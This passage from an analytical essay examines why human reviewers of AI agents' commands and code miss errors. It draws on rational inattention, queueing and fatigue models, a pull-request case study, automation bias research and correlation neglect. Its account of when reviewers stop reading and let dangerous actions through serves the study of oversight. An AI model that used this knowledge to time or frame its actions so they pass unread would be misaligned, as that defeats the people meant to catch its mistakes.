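Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask how far this reassuring result extends. They measure a decision's quality by the payoff of the final action and leave out the effort behind it, since an outside observer usually cares about the outcome and can't see the effort. They prove that advice never lowers average quality when there are only two states, for any number of actions, any payoffs and a broad family of attention costs, including Shannon's. Two states here would mean that outputs are either good or bad and every bad output does the same harm.

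With three states, the result fails. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. (The doctor's attention cost per unit of information is 1.)

| Patient | Share | Payoff from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Not treating a patient always yields zero. Without advice, the doctor investigates before deciding, and treatment decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the investigation leaves a net value of 0.120.

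Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Of the remaining patients, a third are low-risk and two-thirds would be harmed by treatment. The doctor neither treats nor investigates any of them, because the test for ignoring an action is met: the average exponential for treating is (1/3)e + (2/3)e^(−3), or about 0.94, which is below 1. The doctor's decisions are now worth 0.300, which is 17.6% less than without the AI, but the doctor is better off because the net value has risen from 0.120 to 0.300.

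The choice rule implies that low-risk patients lose out when the doctor receives advice. Without advice, the doctor treats about 86% of severe cases, 44% of low-risk cases and 1.4% of patients whom treatment would harm. With advice, the doctor treats all the severe cases and no one else. Without advice, any patient might be a severe case, so every patient is worth investigating, and the doctor also finds many low-risk patients who would benefit from treatment. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, the doctor no longer has that reason to investigate the other patients.

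The same numbers apply to a reviewer if "treat" is replaced by "reject". Suppose 10% of outputs have a serious fault, which causes a loss of 3 if approved, and 30% have a minor fault, which causes a loss of 1. Rejecting a good output causes a loss of 3. A perfect filter for serious faults raises the average loss due to mistakes from 0.236 to 0.300 per output, because the reviewer stops looking for minor faults. Coding agents make mistakes of very different severity, so the three-state case is probably closer to practice than the two-state one. A calculation that uses a single average L can wrongly show that a filter must improve decisions when it makes them worse.

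Chen and colleagues describe another way advice can do harm, by shifting attention to the wrong distinction rather than eliminating it. In their example, a person sorts cases into four categories, three high-stakes and one routine. Advice that a case is probably routine leads the person to give less attention to telling the high-stakes categories apart. The loss is small, about 0.6% of the decision's value, and advice could not do this kind of harm if all categories had equal stakes.

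Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made gradually more informative in a way that lowers the quality of decisions before raising it. Decisions get worse when the advice is good enough to discourage checking but not good enough to replace it. Perfect advice would remove the problem, since the person could follow it without checking.

### Objections to the Shannon cost

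All the numbers for ε* depend on using mutual information to measure the effort that attention takes, and there are several reasons to doubt that real attention works this way.

The Shannon cost does not depend on how similar good and bad outputs look. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judge which of two colours of ball is more common. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but the Shannon cost is the same if the two possibilities are equally likely in both cases. Likewise, the Shannon cost of spotting a repository name that is wrong by one letter is no higher than that of spotting a command that deletes the whole disk. The measure would fit both cases better if the screen displayed the relevant fact, such as the number of balls of each colour.

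The same survey also describes a 1977 experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual location. Under the Shannon cost, the errors would not depend on how likely the location was, because rare events are as easy to distinguish as common ones. This matters for oversight because dangerous commands are rare and appear where the developer has learned to expect harmless ones. The theory also implies that certainty takes less time as bad commands become rarer. In the example, knowing for certain whether each command is good takes 61 seconds per command at ε = 0.3% but only 24 seconds at ε = 0.1%, although the commands are no shorter. For both reasons, the catch rates in the table are probably too optimistic at low error rates.

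*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) instead assigns a fixed cost to each check, in a model where readers can ignore a research finding, trust it or verify it. Verifying is at least as good as trusting only if the finding's reliability is at most 1 − c/D, where c is the cost of checking and D is the damage from trusting something false. In the notation used here, the developer reads only if ε is at least c/L. If reading a command thoroughly takes 24 seconds, then c = 0.2 and the threshold is 0.2%. The developer therefore reads every command and catches every error at ε = 0.3%, but reads nothing at ε = 0.1%, so approved errors rise from zero to 100 per 100,000 commands.

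With a fixed cost, improving the agent can therefore do more damage than under the Shannon cost, where approved errors stayed almost level. The threshold is less sensitive to the stakes, since doubling L only halves it instead of dividing it by more than 50. A fixed cost is more realistic in Sims's example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well. Opening the cloud provider's page to see what a role permits is similar. Reading a short command is closer to the Shannon case, since a developer can glance at it and look harder if something seems odd.

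Other cost functions can remove the threshold. One example replaces κH(ε) with a quadratic measure of uncertainty, kε(1 − ε). Chen and colleagues use a measure of this kind to show that advice can leave even the decision-maker worse off, which never happens under the Shannon cost. With r = 1 and L = 100, a developer who faces the quadratic cost catches every bad command, however rare, as long as k is below about 2,550. At k = 1,000, they reject 9.5% of commands when ε = 0.3% and 3.2% when ε = 0.1%, including every bad one. When k is above about 2,550, a threshold returns, and at k = 3,000 it is about 0.15%.

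The two measures differ in how much attention it takes to become nearly certain that a command is good. The slope of entropy becomes infinite as the probability of an error approaches zero, so ruling out the last trace of risk always takes more attention than it is worth. The slope of the quadratic measure stays finite. Whether a careful reviewer ever stops looking therefore depends on the slope of the cost function near certainty, which nobody can infer from a log of verdicts.

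The logit form of the choice rule is specific to the Shannon cost, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other rules. But for every cost covered by the two-state theorem of Chen and colleagues, the share of errors among approved outputs stays constant while review is active. Under the quadratic cost with k = 1,000, that constant is zero. The theorem does not cover a fixed cost per check, and under that cost the share jumps from zero to ε at the threshold.

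Another objection is that somebody with too little attention to read commands can hardly solve an optimisation problem about which ones to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people only have to behave as if they had solved it, and that they can find a good policy once, or learn one gradually, and then reuse it. They expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions and worst for new ones that people must make quickly. A driver, for example, knows where to look for traffic signs but not what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Permission prompts are very repetitive, which favours the theory, but a command that does serious damage may be unlike anything the developer has learned to look for.

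The developer also needs some idea of ε. The theory doesn't require this belief to be correct, but a wrong belief distorts both what the developer chooses to examine and the verdict they reach. A developer who believes ε is below the threshold reads nothing, so they have little chance of learning from the commands that they are wrong.

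## Time limits, queues and fatigue

In the models of rational inattention, the developer can always read one more command by incurring the attention cost, κ. But a working day has a fixed number of minutes, and once the developer has used them up, they can't read another command that day, however large the loss from a bad one would be.

### How often to look

*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, models a supervisor who takes a reading from a system, adjusts the controls and leaves them alone until the next reading. Each reading takes time, but the last one becomes less useful as the system drifts. The best interval between readings gives the highest average gain after subtracting a penalty for the readings.

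A simplified version fits a developer who monitors an agent instead of approving each command. Suppose the agent goes off track once every 200 minutes on average, and each minute off track wastes a minute of work. A look takes the developer one minute and puts the agent right. If the developer looks every T minutes, the cost per minute is about

1/T + T/400.

A developer who checks an agent at regular intervals spends time looking and also loses the work the agent does after it goes off track. On average, the agent goes off track halfway between two looks, so longer intervals mean more lost work. In this example, the total time lost is lowest when the developer looks every 20 minutes. For an agent four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles, to 40 minutes.

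Checking one agent takes a twentieth of the developer's time, so 20 agents fill the day. With 40 agents, the developer can check each one only once every 40 minutes, which would be the best interval if a check took four minutes instead of one. In economic terms, the shortage gives the developer's time a shadow price four times its ordinary price.

The shortage also limits how the developer can respond to higher stakes. If every agent's mistakes became four times as harmful, a developer with one agent would check it every 10 minutes. The developer with 40 agents would still check each one every 40 minutes, and could check one more often only by checking another less often.

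*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same limit for institutions. The number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time the reviewers have. If it does, reviewers must leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly.

The US patent office sets the hours that examiners get for each application, which makes it possible to test how time limits affect their reviews. The average is about 19 hours, but examiners get fewer hours for the same kind of application after each promotion, and a senior examiner at GS-14 gets roughly half as many as a junior one at GS-7. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions to avoid comparing different people's habits. According to Naito's summary, examiners searched less and granted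 more patents after a promotion, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Examiners also gain experience as they rise, which might explain faster work, but it is harder to see why experience would make the extra patents worse. The highest promotions also let examiners decide without a supervisor's signature, so those promotions change two things at once. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can show why not. Rejecting an application therefore means finding earlier inventions and writing an argument, while granting it takes much less work, so an examiner who runs out of time tends to approve. A permission prompt also favors approval, because a refusal usually leaves the developer with a problem to sort out.

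### When other cases are waiting

Patent examiners have a set number of hours per case. In many other jobs, the time available for each case depends on how many people are waiting. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments* gives the example of a triage nurse who could order another test for a patient. The test would probably improve the diagnosis, but everyone else would wait longer.

The same thing happens when several agents send their prompts to one developer. In the running example, approving a bad command costs 100, rejecting a good one costs 1, and a thorough reading takes 24 seconds, which costs 0.2. Suppose 0.8% of commands are bad. Approving a command unread then loses 0.8 on average, so reading it is well worth 0.2. But if two other agents are waiting, and their time is worth as much as the developer's, the reading costs 0.6. If four are waiting, it costs 1.0, and the developer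 does better to approve the command unread. The agent is no more reliable than before and the stakes are the same. (An idle agent probably costs less than an idle person, so in practice the queue would have to be longer.)

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out the best policy for somebody who can run a series of imperfect tests on each case. The person should keep testing while their belief about the case lies within an interval, and stop once they are sure enough either way. The interval shrinks as the queue grows, so the person should settle for less certainty. If it shrinks far enough to exclude their initial belief, they should decide without any test.

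They also show that a person with a queue should sometimes decide against the test results, which would never be right without one. For example, suppose a developer's quick look at a command raises the probability that it is bad from 0.3% to 0.9%. Approving it now loses 0.90 on average and rejecting it loses 0.99, so approval is still slightly better. The developer would look again if nobody were waiting, but should approve the command despite the warning sign if the queue is long.

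Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory to AI outputs that wait for human review. Their reviewer glances at an output and forms an estimate, π, of the probability that it contains an error. Further reading reduces the remaining risk at a rate v. If v is 2 per hour, half an hour of reading cuts the risk to 37% of what it was. Let θ be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything in the queue. The reviewer should read an output only if its risk is above

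π* = θ/(vL),

and should then keep reading until the risk has fallen to π*. The reason is that an hour's reading is worth vLπ at the current level of risk, and it stops being worthwhile when that value falls to θ. Every output that the reviewer reads therefore leaves with the same remaining risk, however risky it was at first. Under rational inattention, the share of errors among approved outputs also stayed constant while review was active. Here, that constant level rises with the queue.

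Waiting times increase steeply as a reviewer gets close to full load. If ρ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), other things being equal. This factor is 1 for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, outputs keep arriving at the same rate, but more of them look risky. The risky outputs need more reading and more repairs, so the queue lengthens, θ triples and the threshold π* rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer used to spend about half an hour on an output with a 30% risk of error, but now passes it without reading it.

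Despite the higher threshold, their parameters imply that the reviewer leaves only about 10% of outputs unread, down from 25%, because so few low-risk ones remain. But the reviewer stops reading the others much sooner, and the number of undetected errors rises from about 9 to 32 per 100 outputs. It would have been about 11 if the value of the reviewer's time had not changed. Most of the increase therefore comes from shallower reading, and a manager who counted only unread outputs would think that review had improved.

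Skimming doesn't necessarily save time either, because some of the missed errors have to be repaired later. In another of their examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average. Reviewing AI output takes half an hour, but 15% of outputs later need more than two hours of repairs. AI therefore cuts the average time per task to 51 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours on average, using AI raises the mean wait before somebody starts on it from 33 to 42 minutes, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours.

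Real people may follow these policies only loosely. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment on a sequential testing model of this kind. Participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, so their diagnoses were less accurate and the queues did more harm than necessary. This weakens the prediction that reviewers stop reading whenever work piles up. It also suggests that reviews may be less careful than the model predicts when the queue is short.

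### A reviewer who tires

Queueing models assume that a reviewer reads as well in the hundredth hour as in the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops this assumption in a simulation of a person overseeing a coding agent. An automatic guard gives each of the agent's actions a risk score and escalates those above a cut-off to the reviewer for approval. All other actions run without approval.

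Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C reviews and then gets steadily worse. The probability of catching a dangerous action at review number n is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran 125 agent actions through this model and varied how many the guard escalated. A dangerous action could get through if the guard didn't escalate it or if the tired reviewer approved it.

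| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer who sees every action gets tired and stops fewer dangerous ones than a reviewer who sees about two-thirds of them. If the reviewer never tired, a guard that filters the actions before review would not help, and it could do harm by leaving out a dangerous one.

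Turan warns that this is a result about a model. Nobody fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers, and the finding follows directly from assuming that, after the first C reviews, reliability falls with each one. Turan also chose the 125 actions to be difficult and was the only person to label them. Because the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, the model probably understates the share of dangerous actions that would run with a real reviewer.

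Fatigue alone would not produce this result, though. Suppose the guard's scores were random. Every additional review would then have at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, if it was one, and would not affect the reviews that came before it. Escalating everything would be best, even with an exhausted reviewer. Escalating fewer actions helps only if the guard leaves out mostly harmless ones, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier. How well the guard sorts therefore matters as much as the fatigue curve, and a company that wanted to apply Turan's result would need to measure both. (The fall in the catch rate over a session is something that an organisation can measure with its own reviewers.)

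### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

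Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

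The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about 50%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65 even though the share fell. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99.

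The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and approved about twice as many without comment. This is what we would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of time for careful review and handle the rest as quickly as possible. It doesn't prove that the limit was physical, since three commented reviews a month is hardly a full workload. Comments are also an imperfect measure of careful review, because a reviewer can read closely and approve without comment, or comment only on spelling.

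The data give little support to the idea that reviewers trusted AI code too much. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month and found that humans were just as likely to review them. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments, and their reviews took about 20% longer. As the load grew, review became less thorough across the company, not only for AI-written code.

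*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in pull requests from 224 organisations. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes, and the two rates converged. This may reflect reduced attention, though longer changes could lower the ratio even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects, though some maintainers may have read the code without recording a review.

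There was little sign that code got worse as review at the company became much thinner. The merge rate, which is close to the approval rate defined earlier, stayed nearly level, moving from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors did not open bug fixes more often than new features.

Like any approval rate, the merge rate provides very little information about review by itself. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after approval, and He and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and reverts don't capture problems that people patch later or never trace to a particular change. Even with a stable revert share, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, though pull requests rose faster.

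Even a perfect measure of errors among approved changes would not show whether reviewers were still catching anything. In the rational inattention example, the developer caught a much smaller share of the agent's mistakes after the agent improved, but the revert rate among approved commands would not have changed. The company's flat revert rate is therefore as consistent with careful reviewers and unchanged code as with better code and reviewers who catch much less.

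### A few seconds per case

Sometimes the time per case is so short that it shows the oversight is nominal, even without data on errors. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) described a program at the US health insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company considered acceptable for it. The program passed mismatches to a company doctor, who signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at once took ten seconds.

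At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If opening a patient's file and reading the relevant page takes only a minute, the doctors could have done this for at most 2% of the claims, even if they spent no time at all on the others. Unless they somehow knew which 2% to open, they could have caught at most about 2% of wrong refusals. (Here the machine's output is a refusal, so a doctor who signs it is approving the output.)

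Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. If so, L is lower, since a wrong refusal leaves the patient with a bill rather than without treatment, but the review is still just as short. Cigna could more plausibly argue that comparing the codes was so simple that no doctor needed to check it, but then the doctor's signature would have added nothing.

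The evidence about military targeting is weaker and the stakes are far higher. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

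The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Nobody outside the military can check whether its description or the officers' account is right. An anonymous officer recalled the 20-second figure, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds come from company documents. If the officers' account is accurate, the review could have caught cases where the system marked a woman by mistake, but not cases where it marked the wrong man.

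Twenty seconds can be enough for an analyst to confirm a target if a colleague has already spent an hour assembling the evidence. The reviewer needs enough time to reach the fact that separates a good output from a bad one. A review too short for that can't be substantive, but a long recorded time doesn't prove that a review was substantive, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while away.

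### Sending the reviewer fewer cases

One remedy is selective escalation, asking the reviewer only about outputs that seem risky. This shortens the queue and makes each remaining prompt more worth reading. When 0.07% of commands were bad, the developer in the running example approved everything unread, and 70 bad commands per 100,000 got through. Suppose the program can run 80,000 harmless commands without asking. The other 20,000 still include all 70 bad ones, so the share of prompts with a bad command rises to 0.35%. Reading is worthwhile again, and only about 14 bad commands get through. Removing good commands from the queue therefore works much better than the earlier filter for bad ones, which led the developer to read less.

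The drawback is that nobody looks at the exempt commands. If 10 of the 70 bad ones were among them, all 10 would run, and the total would be about 24 instead of 14. That is still far fewer than 70, but it depends on sorting commands accurately. In Turan's simulation, where the sorting was poor, 42% of dangerous actions ran even at the best setting for C = 25. The company in He and colleagues' study took a similar approach late in the period, sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that humans no longer read.

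The other remedy is to limit how much work can reach a reviewer. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, proposes hard caps on daily caseloads and a ban on approving cases in batches. Either would have made Cigna's procedure impossible. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito argues that hiring more reviewers is a poor substitute for such limits if the load grows at a compound rate. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load offsets only 11.4. A limit on submissions stops that source of growth. According to Naito, arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026.

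This argument applies best where anyone can submit, as with patents or scientific papers. A hospital's caseload depends on its patients, so its reviewers have a better chance of keeping up. Naito also simulated a cap on the load, with a slow route for submissions over the cap, and found that it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. Naito assumed the ranges for growth and capacity, and most of the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

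A cap gives reviewers time but no reason to use it. A developer whose agent errs less often than the always-approve threshold would still approve every command unread, and would just finish earlier. Caps also make people wait, and Naito acknowledges that the waits can be unfair. For example, a scheme that estimates workload from page counts may penalise an applicant whose case is long but simple, while a wealthy applicant can pay to get round the limit.

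The number of doctors needed is easier to estimate. At one minute each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 5,000 hours instead of 100, or about 16 doctors working full time for the two months. At five minutes each, they would have taken nearly 80 doctors. An insurer that did not want to hire that many could have let the claims wait or paid the cheapest ones without review.

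## Automation bias and how it differs from rational inattention

A reviewer with plenty of time and a short queue can still approve a bad output, because they may see the evidence against it and follow the machine's recommendation anyway. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem that the automation failed to report. In an error of commission, the person follows a recommendation that is wrong. Approving the administrative role is an error of commission because the agent proposed it, but only a developer who read the role's name has approved it despite seeing evidence against it.

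*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces both kinds of error to attention. In this model, a person who works with a reliable system while busy with other tasks becomes more inclined to leave it unchecked. They then consult fewer of the sources that could contradict the system, or look at those sources without taking in what they mean. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the system is right, and each uneventful day strengthens the habit. When the system does fail, the person misses the failure or acts on the bad advice, and is more attentive for a while afterward.

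Rational inattention also predicts less checking when a system is reliable or other work competes for attention, but for a different reason. A rationally inattentive developer checks less because checking has become less valuable, whereas in the attentional model people check less partly because skipping a check had no bad consequences last time. Rational inattention also does not explain why somebody would look at decisive evidence and discount it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Both problems should be easier to correct if people had only misjudged the odds.

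Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared a missing recommendation with a wrong one. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly several times in a row. Then, without warning, the aid gave some participants no diagnosis and others a wrong one. Accuracy fell in both groups, but much further when the aid was wrong. People who got no diagnosis at least knew they had to find the fault themselves. A reviewer is therefore probably better off with an agent that stops when unsure than with one that guesses.

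### Weaker discrimination or a shifted criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering, separates two reasons for a low catch rate. Suppose that reading a command leaves the developer with an impression of how suspicious it is, which we can express as a number. For good commands this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For bad commands the mean is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), so d′ measures how well the developer can tell the two apart. The developer rejects every command whose number exceeds a criterion, c. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

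h = Φ(d′ − c) and f = Φ(−c).

The table compares three developers at an error rate of 1%, with L = 100 and r = 1 as before.

| | Careful | Higher criterion | Weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Catch rate h | 84% | 31% | 31% |
| False-rejection rate f | 16% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Responsiveness h − f | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Approval rate | 83% | 99% | 84% |
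| Average loss per command | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Two of these developers catch only 31% of bad commands, but they need different help. The one with the higher criterion notices the warning signs but needs more of them before rejecting a command, so an instruction to be more suspicious could work. The same instruction would mostly make the one with weaker discrimination reject more good commands. That developer needs a clearer display or more time.

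A high criterion isn't necessarily a bias. The criterion that minimises the average loss is

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[(1 − ε)r/(εL)].

With d′ = 2, this gives a criterion of almost exactly 1 when ε is 1% and 2.15 when ε is 0.1%. A developer whose eyesight and judgement have not changed should therefore catch only 44% of bad commands after the agent improves, down from 84%. A criterion of 2.5 is a bias at an error rate of 1%, because it would be right only if one command in 2,000 were bad.

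Rational inattention also looks like a shifted criterion. Dividing one equation of the choice rule by the other gives

[h/(1 − h)] / [f/(1 − f)] = e^((L + r)/κ),

which is about 57 in the running example (κ = 25), at every error rate at which the developer reads at all. An analyst who measured discrimination by this ratio would find it constant and would see only the criterion move, until errors became rare enough for the developer to stop reading. So a reviewer's h and f cannot by themselves show whether the reviewer is biased. The analyst also needs to know the error rate, the stakes and how much effort a closer look would have taken.

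### Steady machines and rare targets

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and fixed malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

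Participants detected about 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Limited attention easily explains why the extra tasks mattered, but the effect of constant reliability is harder to explain. The constant groups included people whose automated routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so a low error rate can't account for the whole gap. One could still argue that the behavior was rational, because people whose machine keeps changing in reliability have to check more often to find out how good it currently is.

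People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even without a machine's advice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later research attributes this increase to people wanting stronger evidence before they report a rare target and giving up the search sooner.

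Some of these misses are mistaken keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who rarely see a target get into a rhythm of quick "no" answers and often press the key before they can stop themselves. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A permission prompt could offer the same chance by waiting a few seconds before running an approved command. This would help a developer who noticed the administrative role just after pressing Yes, but not one who never noticed it.

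The rarity of each kind of error also matters. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals may do better, because missing a real gun could get someone killed. Still, if 1% of an agent's commands are bad and most of those are harmless typos, the developer may get plenty of practice at catching typos and almost none at catching a command that grants an administrative role.

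### When a missed error proves complacency

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that researchers were too quick to infer complacency from missed errors. A person watching several things can't look at all of them all the time, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some events. A miss therefore shows complacency only if the person looked less often than an optimal monitor would have.

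In the sampling model described earlier, for example, a developer checks an agent every 20 minutes. If a warning can appear at any moment and disappears after five minutes, the developer sees it only one time in four, although no other schedule would be better overall. Similarly, the best policy under rational inattention caught just 27% of bad commands at an error rate of 0.1%. A manager would be wrong to call a developer who followed that policy complacent for missing the other 73%.

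One reply to Moray and Inagaki is to measure how much people check instead of how much they miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave participants a simulated life-support system and an aid that diagnosed its faults. A definite set of readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, and the researchers recorded which ones participants opened. Participants often opened too few, but the standard was complete verification, so the result is only a partial reply. If every reading takes effort and the aid is nearly always right, the best policy may be to open only some of the readings.

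In a later experiment, participants whose automation varied in reliability again monitored it better than those whose automation had constant reliability, and the researchers found no sign that they had neglected their other tasks to do so. This suggests that the constant-reliability group had attention to spare, though using it might still have taken effort.

Parasuraman and Manzey discuss people who open every relevant reading and still follow the wrong diagnosis. These cases are the hardest for Moray and Inagaki to explain, because these people monitored the system fully and a better schedule for looking would not have helped them.

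### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one way people can make mistakes even with all the evidence in view. It assumes that people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same facts. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose 1% of commands are bad, so the odds that a command is bad are 1 to 99. One command contains a role name that looks too broad. Such names are 30 times as common among bad commands as among good ones, which raises the odds to 30 to 99. But according to a note in the project files, the account is only for testing. If such notes are ten times as common with good commands as with bad ones, the odds fall to 3 to 99, or about 0.03. With L = 100 and r = 1, rejection is worthwhile whenever the odds exceed 0.01, so the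 developer should still reject the command.

Now the agent reports that the command is safe, based only on the same note. The report adds no evidence, but a developer who counts it as new evidence divides the odds by ten again, gets 0.003 and approves the command.

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for combining the two badly. Assistance makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger. A simple version shows how this depends on the overlap. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate some quantity from readings that are equally accurate and have independent errors, and what everybody knows beforehand is worth one more reading. The person has H readings, the AI has A, and the person has already seen a share s of the AI's. The person's average squared error is 1/(1 + H) without the AI. If they treat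 the AI's estimate as entirely new, it becomes

1/(1 + H + A) + 2sA/(1 + H + A)².

The AI's advice makes the person less accurate whenever A < (2s − 1)(1 + H). This never happens if at most half of the AI's readings overlap with the person's. With H = 8 and s = 0.75, the advice does harm when the AI has fewer than 4.5 readings and helps when it has more. Above about 9.4 readings, the AI alone is more accurate than the person with its advice.

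Amin and colleagues find the same progression at intermediate overlap, from people deciding alone, to people deciding with AI assistance, to the AI deciding alone. At high overlap, the assisted stage disappears. They conclude that full automation eventually becomes the best option if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the person keeps making the same mistake forever. But the overlap between a developer and a coding agent may well be high, because much of what the developer knows about a command comes from files and logs that the agent has also read.

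People can also be biased against automation. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation, relying on it too much, from disuse, neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed radiologists chest x-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading and ignored the overlap between the two.

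These two mistakes can partly offset each other. If the developer in the example gave the agent's report only a third of its apparent weight, the odds would fall from 0.03 to 0.014, and the developer would still correctly reject the command. Persuading reviewers to trust an AI more could therefore correct one mistake but stop it from offsetting the other. Also, not every reviewer necessarily defers to the AI. A radiologist starts from an image and years of training in how to read it, whereas a developer at a prompt starts from the agent's finished proposal.

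### People overseeing AI agents

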